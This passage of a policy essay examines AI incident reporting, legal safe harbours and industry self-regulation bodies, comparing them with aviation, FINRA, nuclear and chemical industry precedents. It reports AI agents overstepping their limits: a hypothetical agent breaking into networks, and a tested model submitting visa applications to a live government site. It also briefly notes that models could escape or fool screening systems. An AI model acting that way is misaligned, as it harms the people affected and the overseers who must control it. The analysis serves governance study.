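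For the forged invoice, the 2015 Act might cover a warning about the attacker's method and the internet address the document came from. It would be much less likely to cover an admission that an engineer had removed the spending limit. The 2005 Act protects that sort of admission, but only for health care providers and the organisations they report to. The software company is neither, so it has no comparable protection for the admission, which is the information other developers most need.

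The 2015 Act also has an uncertain future. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November and has since extended it for short periods, most recently to 11 December 2026 through a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee on homeland security, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections until 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

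The lapse in 2025 offered a rough test of whether companies share less without legal protection. The Congressional Research Service had warned in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* that private exchange of threat information "may collapse" without the Act's explicit permissions, but it did not. Errol Weiss, security chief of a group through which health organisations exchange warnings, said the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) notes that other companies also kept sharing but had to reassess their legal risks.

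This is evidence against the simplest version of the reporting model. Habit and trust can apparently keep people sharing for a while after the law stops protecting them. But the protection lapsed for only six weeks, members had shared for years, and many may have expected Congress to restore the law. SAFE would ask companies to start sharing, and to report their own mistakes rather than an attacker's methods.

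### What SAFE can and cannot promise

The Linux Foundation says SAFE is meant to promote learning instead of blame or enforcement, "while respecting existing legal, contractual, and regulatory obligations". The draft, as quoted by TinyFish, also states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." SAFE could hardly offer more protection, because a private body can decide not to punish its own members but cannot cancel a hospital's right to sue or stop a state attorney general from opening a case.

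TinyFish concludes that companies will report less than SAFE hopes, because opposing lawyers in a lawsuit will ask for the same prompts, logs and other evidence that a member keeps so that others can learn. Without some protection, a sensible company would avoid creating records of its own mistakes.

The criticism is stronger for the report than for the logs. American companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, and courts can penalise them for destroying it. A company whose agent has broken into somebody else's network should expect a lawsuit, with or without SAFE. SAFE would add an account, written a few days after the event, of what the company thinks went wrong. That could be very useful to an opposing lawyer, especially if the company later changed its explanation.

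TinyFish also objects that reports would go to the alliance rather than an independent third party. The alliance's later move to the Linux Foundation partly addresses this objection. Neither body is a regulator, so SAFE already has one of the separations that pilots demanded in 1975. But a company reporting to SAFE would have to trust a body that its competitors help to run, a problem that pilots reporting to NASA don't have. SAFE also has no equivalent of the FAA's promise not to use the reports.

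Aviation is also an imperfect model because accidents are among the few things the FAA's protections exclude, although the Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents. Most ASRS reports concern mistakes that hurt nobody, like the pilot's extra 400 feet, whereas SAFE's main categories are break-ins and leaks that have already happened. If Congress copied the aviation waiver word for word, it might protect reports to SAFE about near misses but not those about serious failures.

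The two systems also differ in who reports. A mechanic can report to NASA without asking the airline, and NASA keeps his name out of the record. SAFE would receive reports mainly from organisations, after managers and lawyers had agreed on the wording. An engineer who thought her company was hiding an incident would need a separate way to report it, and protection from her employer as well as from a regulator.

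Some security specialists are more hopeful. In *SAFE Explained*, Ariel Parnes, co-founder of Mitiga, which sells tools for investigating security incidents, distinguishes systems for learning from systems for disclosure. Disclosure rules, such as the four-day deadline that the US financial markets regulator sets for public companies, lead companies to share as little as they can. Parnes thinks that SAFE will work only as a system for learning and that engineers, not lawyers, will shape its discussions.

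That may be true of meetings about a fault that everyone has already repaired. It is less convincing for SAFE's first report, which is also due within four business days and may concern a company about to sue. Lawyers will want to read that report before it is sent.

Companies do sometimes disclose failures without protection from punishment. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Disclosure carried fairly little risk because nobody had processed the applications, and officials might have noticed them anyway. A company whose agent had quietly copied a competitor's files would face a harder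 choice. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

### Protection by contract, custody or law

SAFE's members could protect one another by signing a contract never to use another member's report in a lawsuit, and to warn the report's author if a court demanded a copy. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already limits what recipients can do with shared information. The software company could ask the hospital to accept a similar clause when the hospital buys the agent, perhaps in return for prompt notice of any failure. But these contracts would not bind the unpaid supplier, who has not signed one, or prevent a regulator from acting.

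A promise not to sue works best when it comes from whoever might sue. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) builds on this idea, proposing that AI developers commit not to take legal action against outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith and follow published rules. Ordinary software security has a similar custom. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes how an agreed procedure for telling a software maker about a flaw helps the person reporting it show good faith and avoid a legal dispute. SAFE's members, however, would be reporting their own failures, and most of the people who might sue them are outside the exchange.

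Reports could also go to an organisation that has no stake in them. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports of flaws to everyone who might need to act and delay public disclosure of sensitive ones. Their center would handle flaws that researchers find, but a similar body could receive companies' reports of their own incidents. That body could be a public agency, since NASA (2021) has presented ASRS as a model for other fields. Members might trust it more than an industry exchange, though a court could still order it to hand over any records it kept.

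The custodian could reduce that risk by extracting the technical lesson from a member's report, removing the names and deleting the rest, as NASA does. The member would still hold its own logs, which an injured party could demand in the usual way. The court would get the facts, but not the confidential account the member wrote for other engineers.

Reports are harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation. A report about an unnamed airline pilot could describe any of tens of thousands of people, but only a few companies train frontier models. In July 2026, a report that one of these companies' agents had broken into a website that hosts AI models would have identified OpenAI to most readers. The custodian could wait for several similar cases and describe what they had in common, but that would delay the warning. SAFE's plan for a public report within 30 days would also reveal who was involved,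 unless the member published without its name.

Only lawmakers or regulators can provide the protection these arrangements lack. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends testing "safe harbors" that would protect companies that report early and candidly. It combines them with independent investigations of serious incidents, so companies would not get protection merely for giving their own account. A narrow statute could follow the 2005 Act and make the confidential report privileged while leaving the logs, contracts and witnesses available to a court.

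The US government first threatened AI developers, then offered them leniency. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In November it advised federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents for the next twelve months (Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*). Officials argued that the old standards for taking action could discourage companies from sharing information. They also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026, citing Reuters).

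That advice could change some decisions. If regulators accounted for half of the software company's 30% risk, removing their half would cut the expected cost of reporting to $170,000, less than the $200,000 cost of silence. But each agency has to decide whether to follow the task force's recommendation, and the hospital or a state could still sue. A company that discovered a failure in the eleventh month would also have to guess whether the leniency would outlast the investigation.

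### What victims and the public could lose

In the invented example, the shield takes very little from the hospital. The software company would have kept quiet without it, so the hospital had only a small chance of learning the truth either way. But if customers watched the company more closely and the chance of exposure were 20%, silence would cost it $400,000 on average. Reporting would cost $320,000, so the company would report even without protection. A shield would then add no reports and would only make it harder for the victim to win compensation.

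Lawmakers can't easily tell these two companies apart, and both will say they need protection. In the Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of seeking rules that free them from ordinary law, including immunity from laws against collusion. Broad protection for incident reports would give them another exemption. The November leniency has drawn attention for the same reason. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes it as encouragement not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

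Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of a proposed framework for frontier AI, describes liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, as the backstop behind the framework's other requirements. If a company could escape every penalty by filing a report within ten days, it might spend less on testing and rely on prompt reporting instead.

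Secrecy can do harm even when nobody wants compensation. If an agent has copied a patient's records, she needs to know so that she can watch for fraud. The unpaid supplier needs to know that its invoice went missing because of a forgery, or it may blame the hospital and stop delivering. Both need the basic facts quickly, though they don't need the developer's private analysis.

The aviation rules suggest some limits on a shield for companies that report failures. It could exclude deliberate acts, crimes, and companies that had broken the same rule before. It could expire if the company missed the deadline or left out something important. Lawmakers could also grant it only to companies that told the victims, so that a company could not claim confidentiality against the people it had harmed. The exchange could publish how many reports it received and which faults recurred, so that outsiders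 could ask why members had not repaired a fault listed for a year.

Such conditions make a shield fairer but less attractive. A company unsure whether its failure counts as reckless will ask a lawyer, who may again recommend silence. The FAA can draw a fairly clear line because aviation has detailed rules and long experience of what an honest mistake looks like. People agree much less about how carefully a developer should have isolated an agent, so the first companies to claim protection could not be confident of getting it.

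Aviation handles serious accidents differently. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, publishes its findings and names the airline, but it cannot fine anyone. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can still sue and their lawyers can use the facts that its investigators collect. An equivalent body could investigate the AI break-ins that are too serious for a waiver, but it would need the power to obtain a company's logs without the company's consent, which SAFE does not have.

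## Can an industry body discipline its own members?

Legal protection may persuade a company to report a failure, but it gives the company no reason to follow the safety rule that would have prevented it. To get companies to comply, an industry body has to leave members worse off if they break its rules than if they follow them. SAFE's draft contains no penalties, but the organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken as the model for their standards body can fine and expel its members.

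### How large a penalty has to be

In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of rule-breaking, a company that thinks only about money complies if *c* < *dF*, where *c* is the cost of complying, *d* is the chance that somebody detects a breach, and *F* is what the company then loses.

Suppose a rule requires eight weeks of outside testing before each release, and the delay costs a developer $200 million in sales. If the industry body catches one skipped test in five, the developer will comply only if being caught would cost it more than $1 billion. If the body catches four in five, the loss only has to exceed $250 million. A body that can't impose huge penalties therefore has to be very good at noticing breaches.

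Members of a voluntary body can also resign, which limits how large a penalty it can enforce. If membership brings a developer $150 million in contracts and the body fines it $400 million, the developer saves $250 million by leaving. The founders could write a contract that makes departing members pay anyway, but a company that expected to break the rules might then refuse to join. Publicity helps the body somewhat, since customers may wonder why a developer resigned just after failing a test.

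The commercial harm from complying also changes. Eight weeks of testing does a developer little harm when no rival is close, but a great deal when a competitor is about to release a better model. A penalty that usually deters a developer from skipping the tests may fail when the temptation is greatest. The size of the penalty hardly matters to some companies, which would run the tests anyway because their leaders or staff believe in testing.

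### A standards authority without a government behind it

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States lead the creation of a standards body for frontier AI, which would test the most powerful systems before their release. He wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms, instead of setting up a new federal agency, according to 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), a Chinese news report. Hassabis wrote that the new body's funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because it would need expensive staff and computers, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

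Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have met regularly as a working group since July. They were discussing a joint body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked AI companies in September to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

The White House's draft executive order, which would have put the body under federal oversight, stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relies on The Information's unnamed sources.

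李 reports that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing, incident reporting and auditors, and would also spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Clarifying those promises could be valuable, because an outsider can't show that a company has broken a promise with no fixed meaning.

The working group has not settled whether the authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests some frontier models. Some members think CAISI may lack the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want additional testing alongside it. Developers would find it harder to hide a dangerous ability from both testers if the two shared results. If they worked separately with different methods, a developer could advertise whichever result was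 more favorable.

The authority's reach is also undecided. It would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many makers of open models would probably stay outside the first round, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. If Meta can release a model without the eight weeks of testing, a founding member that complies loses customers to Meta as well as time.

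Nobody has announced what would happen to a company that failed a test or hid an incident. Stan notes that the reports don't specify the authority's enforcement powers, so *F* in the condition for compliance is unknown and could be very small. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the whole plan and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by founding another institution.

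The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December there was no public sign that it had opened, admitted members or published a rule. President Trump told reporters that the companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Under the accord, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

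### Why brokers obey FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but federal law requires nearly every American brokerage firm that deals with the public to join. Its more than 3,000 member firms fund it, but people from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on its board.

Suppose a broker persuades a retired couple to put their savings into a risky fund that pays him a high commission. FINRA's examiners can demand the firm's emails and question the broker under oath. If he refuses to answer, FINRA can bar him from the industry for that alone. FINRA's lawyers bring the case before a panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The panel is usually made up of a professional hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities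 markets, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA imposed nearly $90 million in fines in 2023 and roughly $60 million in 2024. It imposed its largest penalty in 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million. In March 2025 FINRA fined two Robinhood companies another $26 million and ordered $3.75 million in restitution. Some of the conduct in the 2025 case predated the 2021 fine, so the second case is only weak evidence that the first penalty failed to deter Robinhood.

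Fines of that size would not deter the developer in the example, because that would take a potential loss of $1 billion. FINRA's stronger threat is expulsion. Because the law requires membership, a firm that FINRA expels can't keep trading for the public as an independent firm, and *F* becomes the value of most of its business. Even a modest chance of detection can then deter it. An AI developer that left the planned authority, by contrast, could keep selling the same models to the same customers.

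The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without giving the government a chance to review that first.

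FINRA has also missed serious wrongdoing. Its examiners visited Bernard Madoff's firm for years while he ran one of the largest frauds in history. FINRA later said the fraud took place in the firm's investment advice business, which it had no authority to police. The SEC, a public regulator that did have authority over that business, missed the fraud too.

An AI authority could leave a similar gap if its rules covered only tests before release. A developer could then use a dangerous model inside the company for months without breaking any rules. A model that escaped during internal research would do as much harm as one the company had sold.

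FINRA's combination of private funding and public authority appeals to people who design AI oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites FINRA as an example, alongside the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which enforces power grid rules under a federal regulator. Such private bodies can pay more than the government, which helps them compete for experts with the companies they oversee. The paper proposes an institution that would accredit AI auditors, withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. Its authority would cover only the auditors, so someone else would still have to discipline a developer whose auditor reported a breach.

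### How nuclear operators police one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no power to fine anyone. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident turned the public and regulators against every nuclear company, including those that had run their plants well. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the companies concluded that they were "hostages of each other" and would have to police one another.

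INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. For about two weeks, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants watches operators at work, checks equipment and interviews managers. An engineer who runs a similar reactor in another state can recognise a shortcut that a general auditor would miss. The team then gives the company a detailed list of weaknesses and a rating from 1 (best) to 5.

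INPO shares the ratings with the industry's leaders but not with the public. *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes meetings at which chief executives saw how their plants ranked against everyone else's. The head of a badly rated plant had to sit among people whose own reactors might close if his had an accident. Confidentiality made it easier for plant staff to admit problems, but it left people living near a badly rated plant unaware of the rating. In 1992 an appeals court let the federal nuclear regulator withhold INPO reports that an advocacy group had sued to obtain.

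Insurance adds financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that belongs to the plants' owners, sells policies only to INPO members, and INPO's inspections affect the insurer's premiums. A company that resigned to avoid criticism would therefore also have to replace its insurance. Trout, who favours using insurance in this way, acknowledges the likely objection that the Three Mile Island accident happened even though operators already had insurance.

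The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can revoke a nuclear power plant's licence and keeps full-time inspectors at every American plant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites these on-site inspectors as a precedent for placing auditors inside AI organisations.

At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure helped to remove the owner's senior managers, but only after the government had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the commission ordered the reactors to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote a severe letter to the owner's board of directors, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

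Trout calls the American nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation and reports the view that it needs a lasting threat of stricter public rules. INPO's effect is hard to separate from the government's because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The nuclear companies also had the advantage that most of them were regional monopolies in INPO's early years, so a utility could show another utility's engineer around without losing customers. Google would take a much greater risk by letting an OpenAI engineer inspect its next model.

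### What the AI plan lacks

| | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to join | Federal law requires it | Insurance and pressure from other operators | Membership rules undecided |
| Who checks members | Examiners who can demand records and testimony | INPO staff and people from other plants | Certified auditors, and perhaps the authority's own testers |
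| What a member can lose | Fines, suspension or most of its business | Its standing among peers, and money through higher premiums | Not announced |
| Public authority behind it | The SEC | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None planned |

The planned authority resembles INPO more than FINRA because, like INPO, it relies on companies to join voluntarily. AI companies also share a reputation, as nuclear companies do, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But INPO's members know that a regulator can close their plants if peer pressure fails. In the United States, nobody has comparable power over a frontier model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that California's *SB 53* requires incident reports but gives the state no authority over releases.

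Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure. If hospitals refused to buy an AI agent without insurance, and insurers refused to cover models that had failed the authority's tests, a failed test would cost the developer sales. Armilla AI and several other companies already sell insurance for AI failures. So far, according to Trout, these policies cover small and medium accidents. Existing policies usually exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company is around $20 billion. There is therefore little insurance against the disasters that most worry the authority's founders.

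Trout considers whether legislators should require developers to insure against catastrophes. A single mutual insurer, owned by the developers, could then set minimum safety measures and pay for safety research that no company wants to fund alone. This would give an AI authority something close to INPO's link with its insurer, but the arrangement would no longer be purely voluntary because the law would require developers to buy the insurance.

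Large customers could also help without waiting for legislators. Suppose a group of hospitals, banks and government departments that together spend $2 billion a year with a developer agreed to buy only models that had passed the authority's tests. The developer could then lose more money by skipping the tests than the eight-week delay would cost it, even if the authority never fined anyone. This would work only if the buyers kept to the agreement when an uncertified model was cheaper or more capable.

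### Who would do the checking

An industry body can penalize a breach only if someone finds it. Until recently, outside testers mostly examined the models a company chose to show them, often shortly before release. Two developers have now let evaluators work inside their companies.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

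OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Placing evaluators inside a developer should considerably raise the chance of detecting violations. If a manager cancels a test because a rival has just announced a release, someone with access to internal messages may notice within a day, while an annual auditor would probably see only a tidy summary. But six evaluators can't read everything that thousands of employees and AI agents write. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an AI system could screen all of a developer's code for forbidden work. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the screening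 took place every time and that nobody had fooled or sabotaged the system.

OpenAI and its evaluators agree in advance on what the evaluators will examine, which can also leave gaps. An evaluator brought in to study how models reason may never see the records that show why a release went ahead. A bank examiner, by contrast, can follow a suspicious payment into any department.

Redactions can remove the evidence outsiders need to judge a report. In November 2026 METR published an assessment, based on internal data, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and publishing the evidence could have been dangerous, but readers had to trust METR's conclusion without seeing why METR had reached it. The arrangement did not stop METR from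 contradicting the company, since it also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

If an evaluator discovers on 1 March that OpenAI skipped a test, and the model goes on sale on 8 March, a report delayed until April comes too late for the first customers. Both companies could fix this by agreeing to let evaluators tell a public authority such as CAISI about a serious breach immediately, before the public report comes out. A confidential warning would also be less likely to reveal a trade secret or an unrepaired flaw.

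METR's staff have access only by invitation, unlike bank examiners and nuclear inspectors. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain but could not insist on continued access. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that AI companies pay for verification but be barred from choosing their evaluator or influencing the outcome. The paper compares this with drug safety, where companies pay for verification and a government agency decides whether a medicine is safe to sell. It also calls for legislation requiring companies to pay in advance, since an evaluator waiting for its fee is easier to pressure. The planned authority could adopt part of this by collecting a fee from every member and assigning auditors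 itself. Developers could then no longer pick the most lenient auditor, but they might still choose the people who assign auditors.

The small number of experts makes even that separation difficult. 李 reports that the working group has considered METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser to the authority. If she took the post, she would be advising a body that certifies evaluators while running a leading one. Another candidate, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The companies had not formally approached everyone on the list. Both researchers know the field extremely well, but a rule that advisers leave the room when the authority discusses their own organisations would be a sensible minimum.

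*Beyond Training* gives a more technical reason why others shouldn't trust verification from companies that only certify themselves. Its author, Samar Ansari, rated how useful twenty methods of controlling deployed AI would be under four kinds of governance. Under self-regulation, only one method received the top rating, twelve could play a supporting role, and three were impossible to operate. Ansari didn't rate any method impossible to operate under the other three kinds of governance.

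All three methods produce technical evidence about a model while it runs. Suppose a developer promises a hospital that its invoice agent uses the exact version of a model that passed a safety test. A secure chip can issue a signed statement confirming which program it is running, but the hospital needs a reason to trust the signature. If the developer both controls the chip and vouches for it, the hospital still has to take the developer's word. An independent certifier would solve this, but an industry whose members make all the rules doesn't have one.

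The top-rated method was letting outsiders read the reasoning that a model writes while it works. Companies can offer this without any law, and researchers from rival laboratories have already cooperated on it. But Ansari cautions that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person rated the technical readiness of seven of the twenty methods and agreed exactly on five, but this check did not cover how well each method suits self-regulation. The study's definition of self-regulation excludes consortia with independent auditors, so the criticism might not apply to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI if the auditors it certified were truly independent. It would still apply if the three founders chose the auditors, paid them directly and could end their access.

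### When punishing a rival breaks the law

If the authority found that a small developer had released a model without the required tests, Google, Amazon and Microsoft could agree to stop renting computers to the developer until it complied. This penalty would deter almost any developer, but it might be illegal.

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In the 1930s a guild of dress designers tried to stop shops from selling cheap copies of its members' designs. Members refused to supply those shops, and the guild ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke its rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the guild, holding that even if the copying was unlawful, the designers could not band together to punish it.

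A safety purpose is only a partial defence under antitrust law. American engineers once had a rule against competing on price, which they defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because it did not accept that competition itself was too dangerous. An agreement among AI developers to test for the same dangers would be much easier to defend, because it leaves them free to compete on price and quality. An agreement to delay releases for eight weeks is riskier because it restricts what customers can buy.

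In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a group of office-supply shops that bought goods together had expelled a member. It held that courts should treat an expulsion as automatically illegal only in special circumstances, such as when the group controls something that rivals need to compete. Expulsion from a discussion club for AI developers clearly wouldn't qualify, but expulsion from an authority whose certificate every hospital and bank demanded might. The more valuable the certificate, the more a refusal harms a developer, which makes the authority better at deterring breaches but also easier to sue.

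Courts also hold standards bodies responsible for abuses by the people who work for them. In the 1970s a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a letter suggesting that a new safety device for boilers did not meet the society's code. An executive of a competing manufacturer had helped arrange the letter, and salesmen used it against the new device. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982, although the society had gained nothing. An AI authority would run the same risk if an engineer on loan from Google helped write a finding that a rival's model was unsafe.

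The founders have reason to be careful, since Cohere's chief executive made the "cartel" accusation before they had published any rules. Compliance costs are another likely grievance, as 财联社 notes, because smaller laboratories already struggle with high fixed costs and a shortage of computing power. A $5 million test that is a minor expense for Google might be more than a start-up can afford.

A 2004 federal law reduces the antitrust damages that standards bodies can face. It covers only bodies with an open and balanced process, along the lines of *Circular No. A-119*, and doesn't protect the companies that take part. Rules that three developers wrote for themselves would be unlikely to qualify. The authority would improve its position by admitting smaller developers and customers, publishing its criteria, and giving any company it penalised a hearing and an appeal to people who did not work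 for a competitor.

An industry body could also avoid collective punishment. Independent auditors would publish their findings, and each cloud provider, insurer and hospital would decide separately whether to keep doing business with the developer. This is legally safer, but the developer could no longer predict how much business it would lose after a breach, because some customers would stay if they liked the product. If it expected most of them to stay, it might skip a required test.

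FINRA has stronger protection from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that such supervision can displace antitrust law where the two conflict, so brokers can discipline one another in ways that could expose an unsupervised group to antitrust liability. Congress could give an AI authority similar protection by having a federal agency approve its rules and review its penalties. That would bring back the federal oversight that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted.

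## Do voluntary standards change what companies do?

An industry body can write sensible rules and fine members who break them without preventing any harm. To find out whether a standard works, researchers would ideally compare how its members behave with how they would have behaved if they had not joined. Researchers cannot observe the latter, so they compare members with companies that stayed out, but the two groups usually differed before the standard existed.

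Companies that join a voluntary standard may be more or less careful than those that don't. A careful company may join because it already does most of what the rules require and would have to change little. Membership can also attract careless companies, because it makes them look like the careful ones. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), call this effect a "smoke screen". Once every company displays the same commitment, customers and regulators find it harder to identify the careless ones.

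### How a simple comparison misleads

Suppose twenty companies run AI agents. Ten careful companies have 2 security incidents a year each, and ten careless ones have 10 each. Half of the twenty then sign a voluntary standard.

| Who signs | What the standard does | Members' average | Non-members' average | What a simple comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 careful and 2 careless companies | Nothing | 3.6 | 8.4 | Members have 57% fewer incidents |
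| 2 careful and 8 careless companies | Prevents a quarter of members' incidents | 6.3 | 3.6 | Members have 75% more incidents |

The useless standard looks excellent, while the one that prevents 21 incidents a year looks harmful.

Researchers can get a better estimate by comparing how members and non-members change over time. When mostly careless companies sign, members' average falls from 8.4 to 6.3 while non-members' stays at 3.6, which reveals the benefit. But this method assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the standard. Careless companies often have cheap repairs they haven't made yet, so they may improve faster than careful ones with or without a standard.

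Another method relies on an "instrument", something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect how many incidents it has. Suppose one state pays the membership fee for any company based there. Companies in that state will join more often, for a reason unrelated to how careful they are. If they then have fewer incidents than similar companies elsewhere, the standard probably caused the difference. Good instruments are hard to find, and a critic can nearly always think of some way one might affect incidents directly.

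### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The best-studied voluntary programme is the chemical industry's Responsible Care. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. At the end of the 1980s the main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

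The programme's six codes listed more than a hundred management practices but set no targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose how much and where. King and Lenox point out that a plan to use less office paper could have met the requirement. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

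King and Lenox could test the programme because, since 1987, US factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government, whether or not their owners belong to Responsible Care. They used ten years of these reports, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and industry, and scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below that level.

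Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with well-known names. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies typically differed by about 0.8, but it added up over time.

The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left. Membership grew only from 130 to 160 companies in those years, so few companies changed status and the test had little statistical power. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about the claim that Responsible Care made members worse, but they were more confident that it had not made them better.

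Comparing members with non-members may understate the programme's benefits for two reasons. Members may have reported their pollution more honestly than other companies, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The industry's total toxic emissions also fell by nearly half over the decade, and the improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, the programme did some good by pushing non-members to improve, but this would make members look worse in the comparison.

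In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

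Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to account for companies' reasons for joining. An earlier version of their study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates one of these variables with Dow Chemical. If officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow has less extra work to do to meet the programme's codes and is more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant then joins too, although nobody has pressed Dow to clean it up, so any change there should come from the programme.

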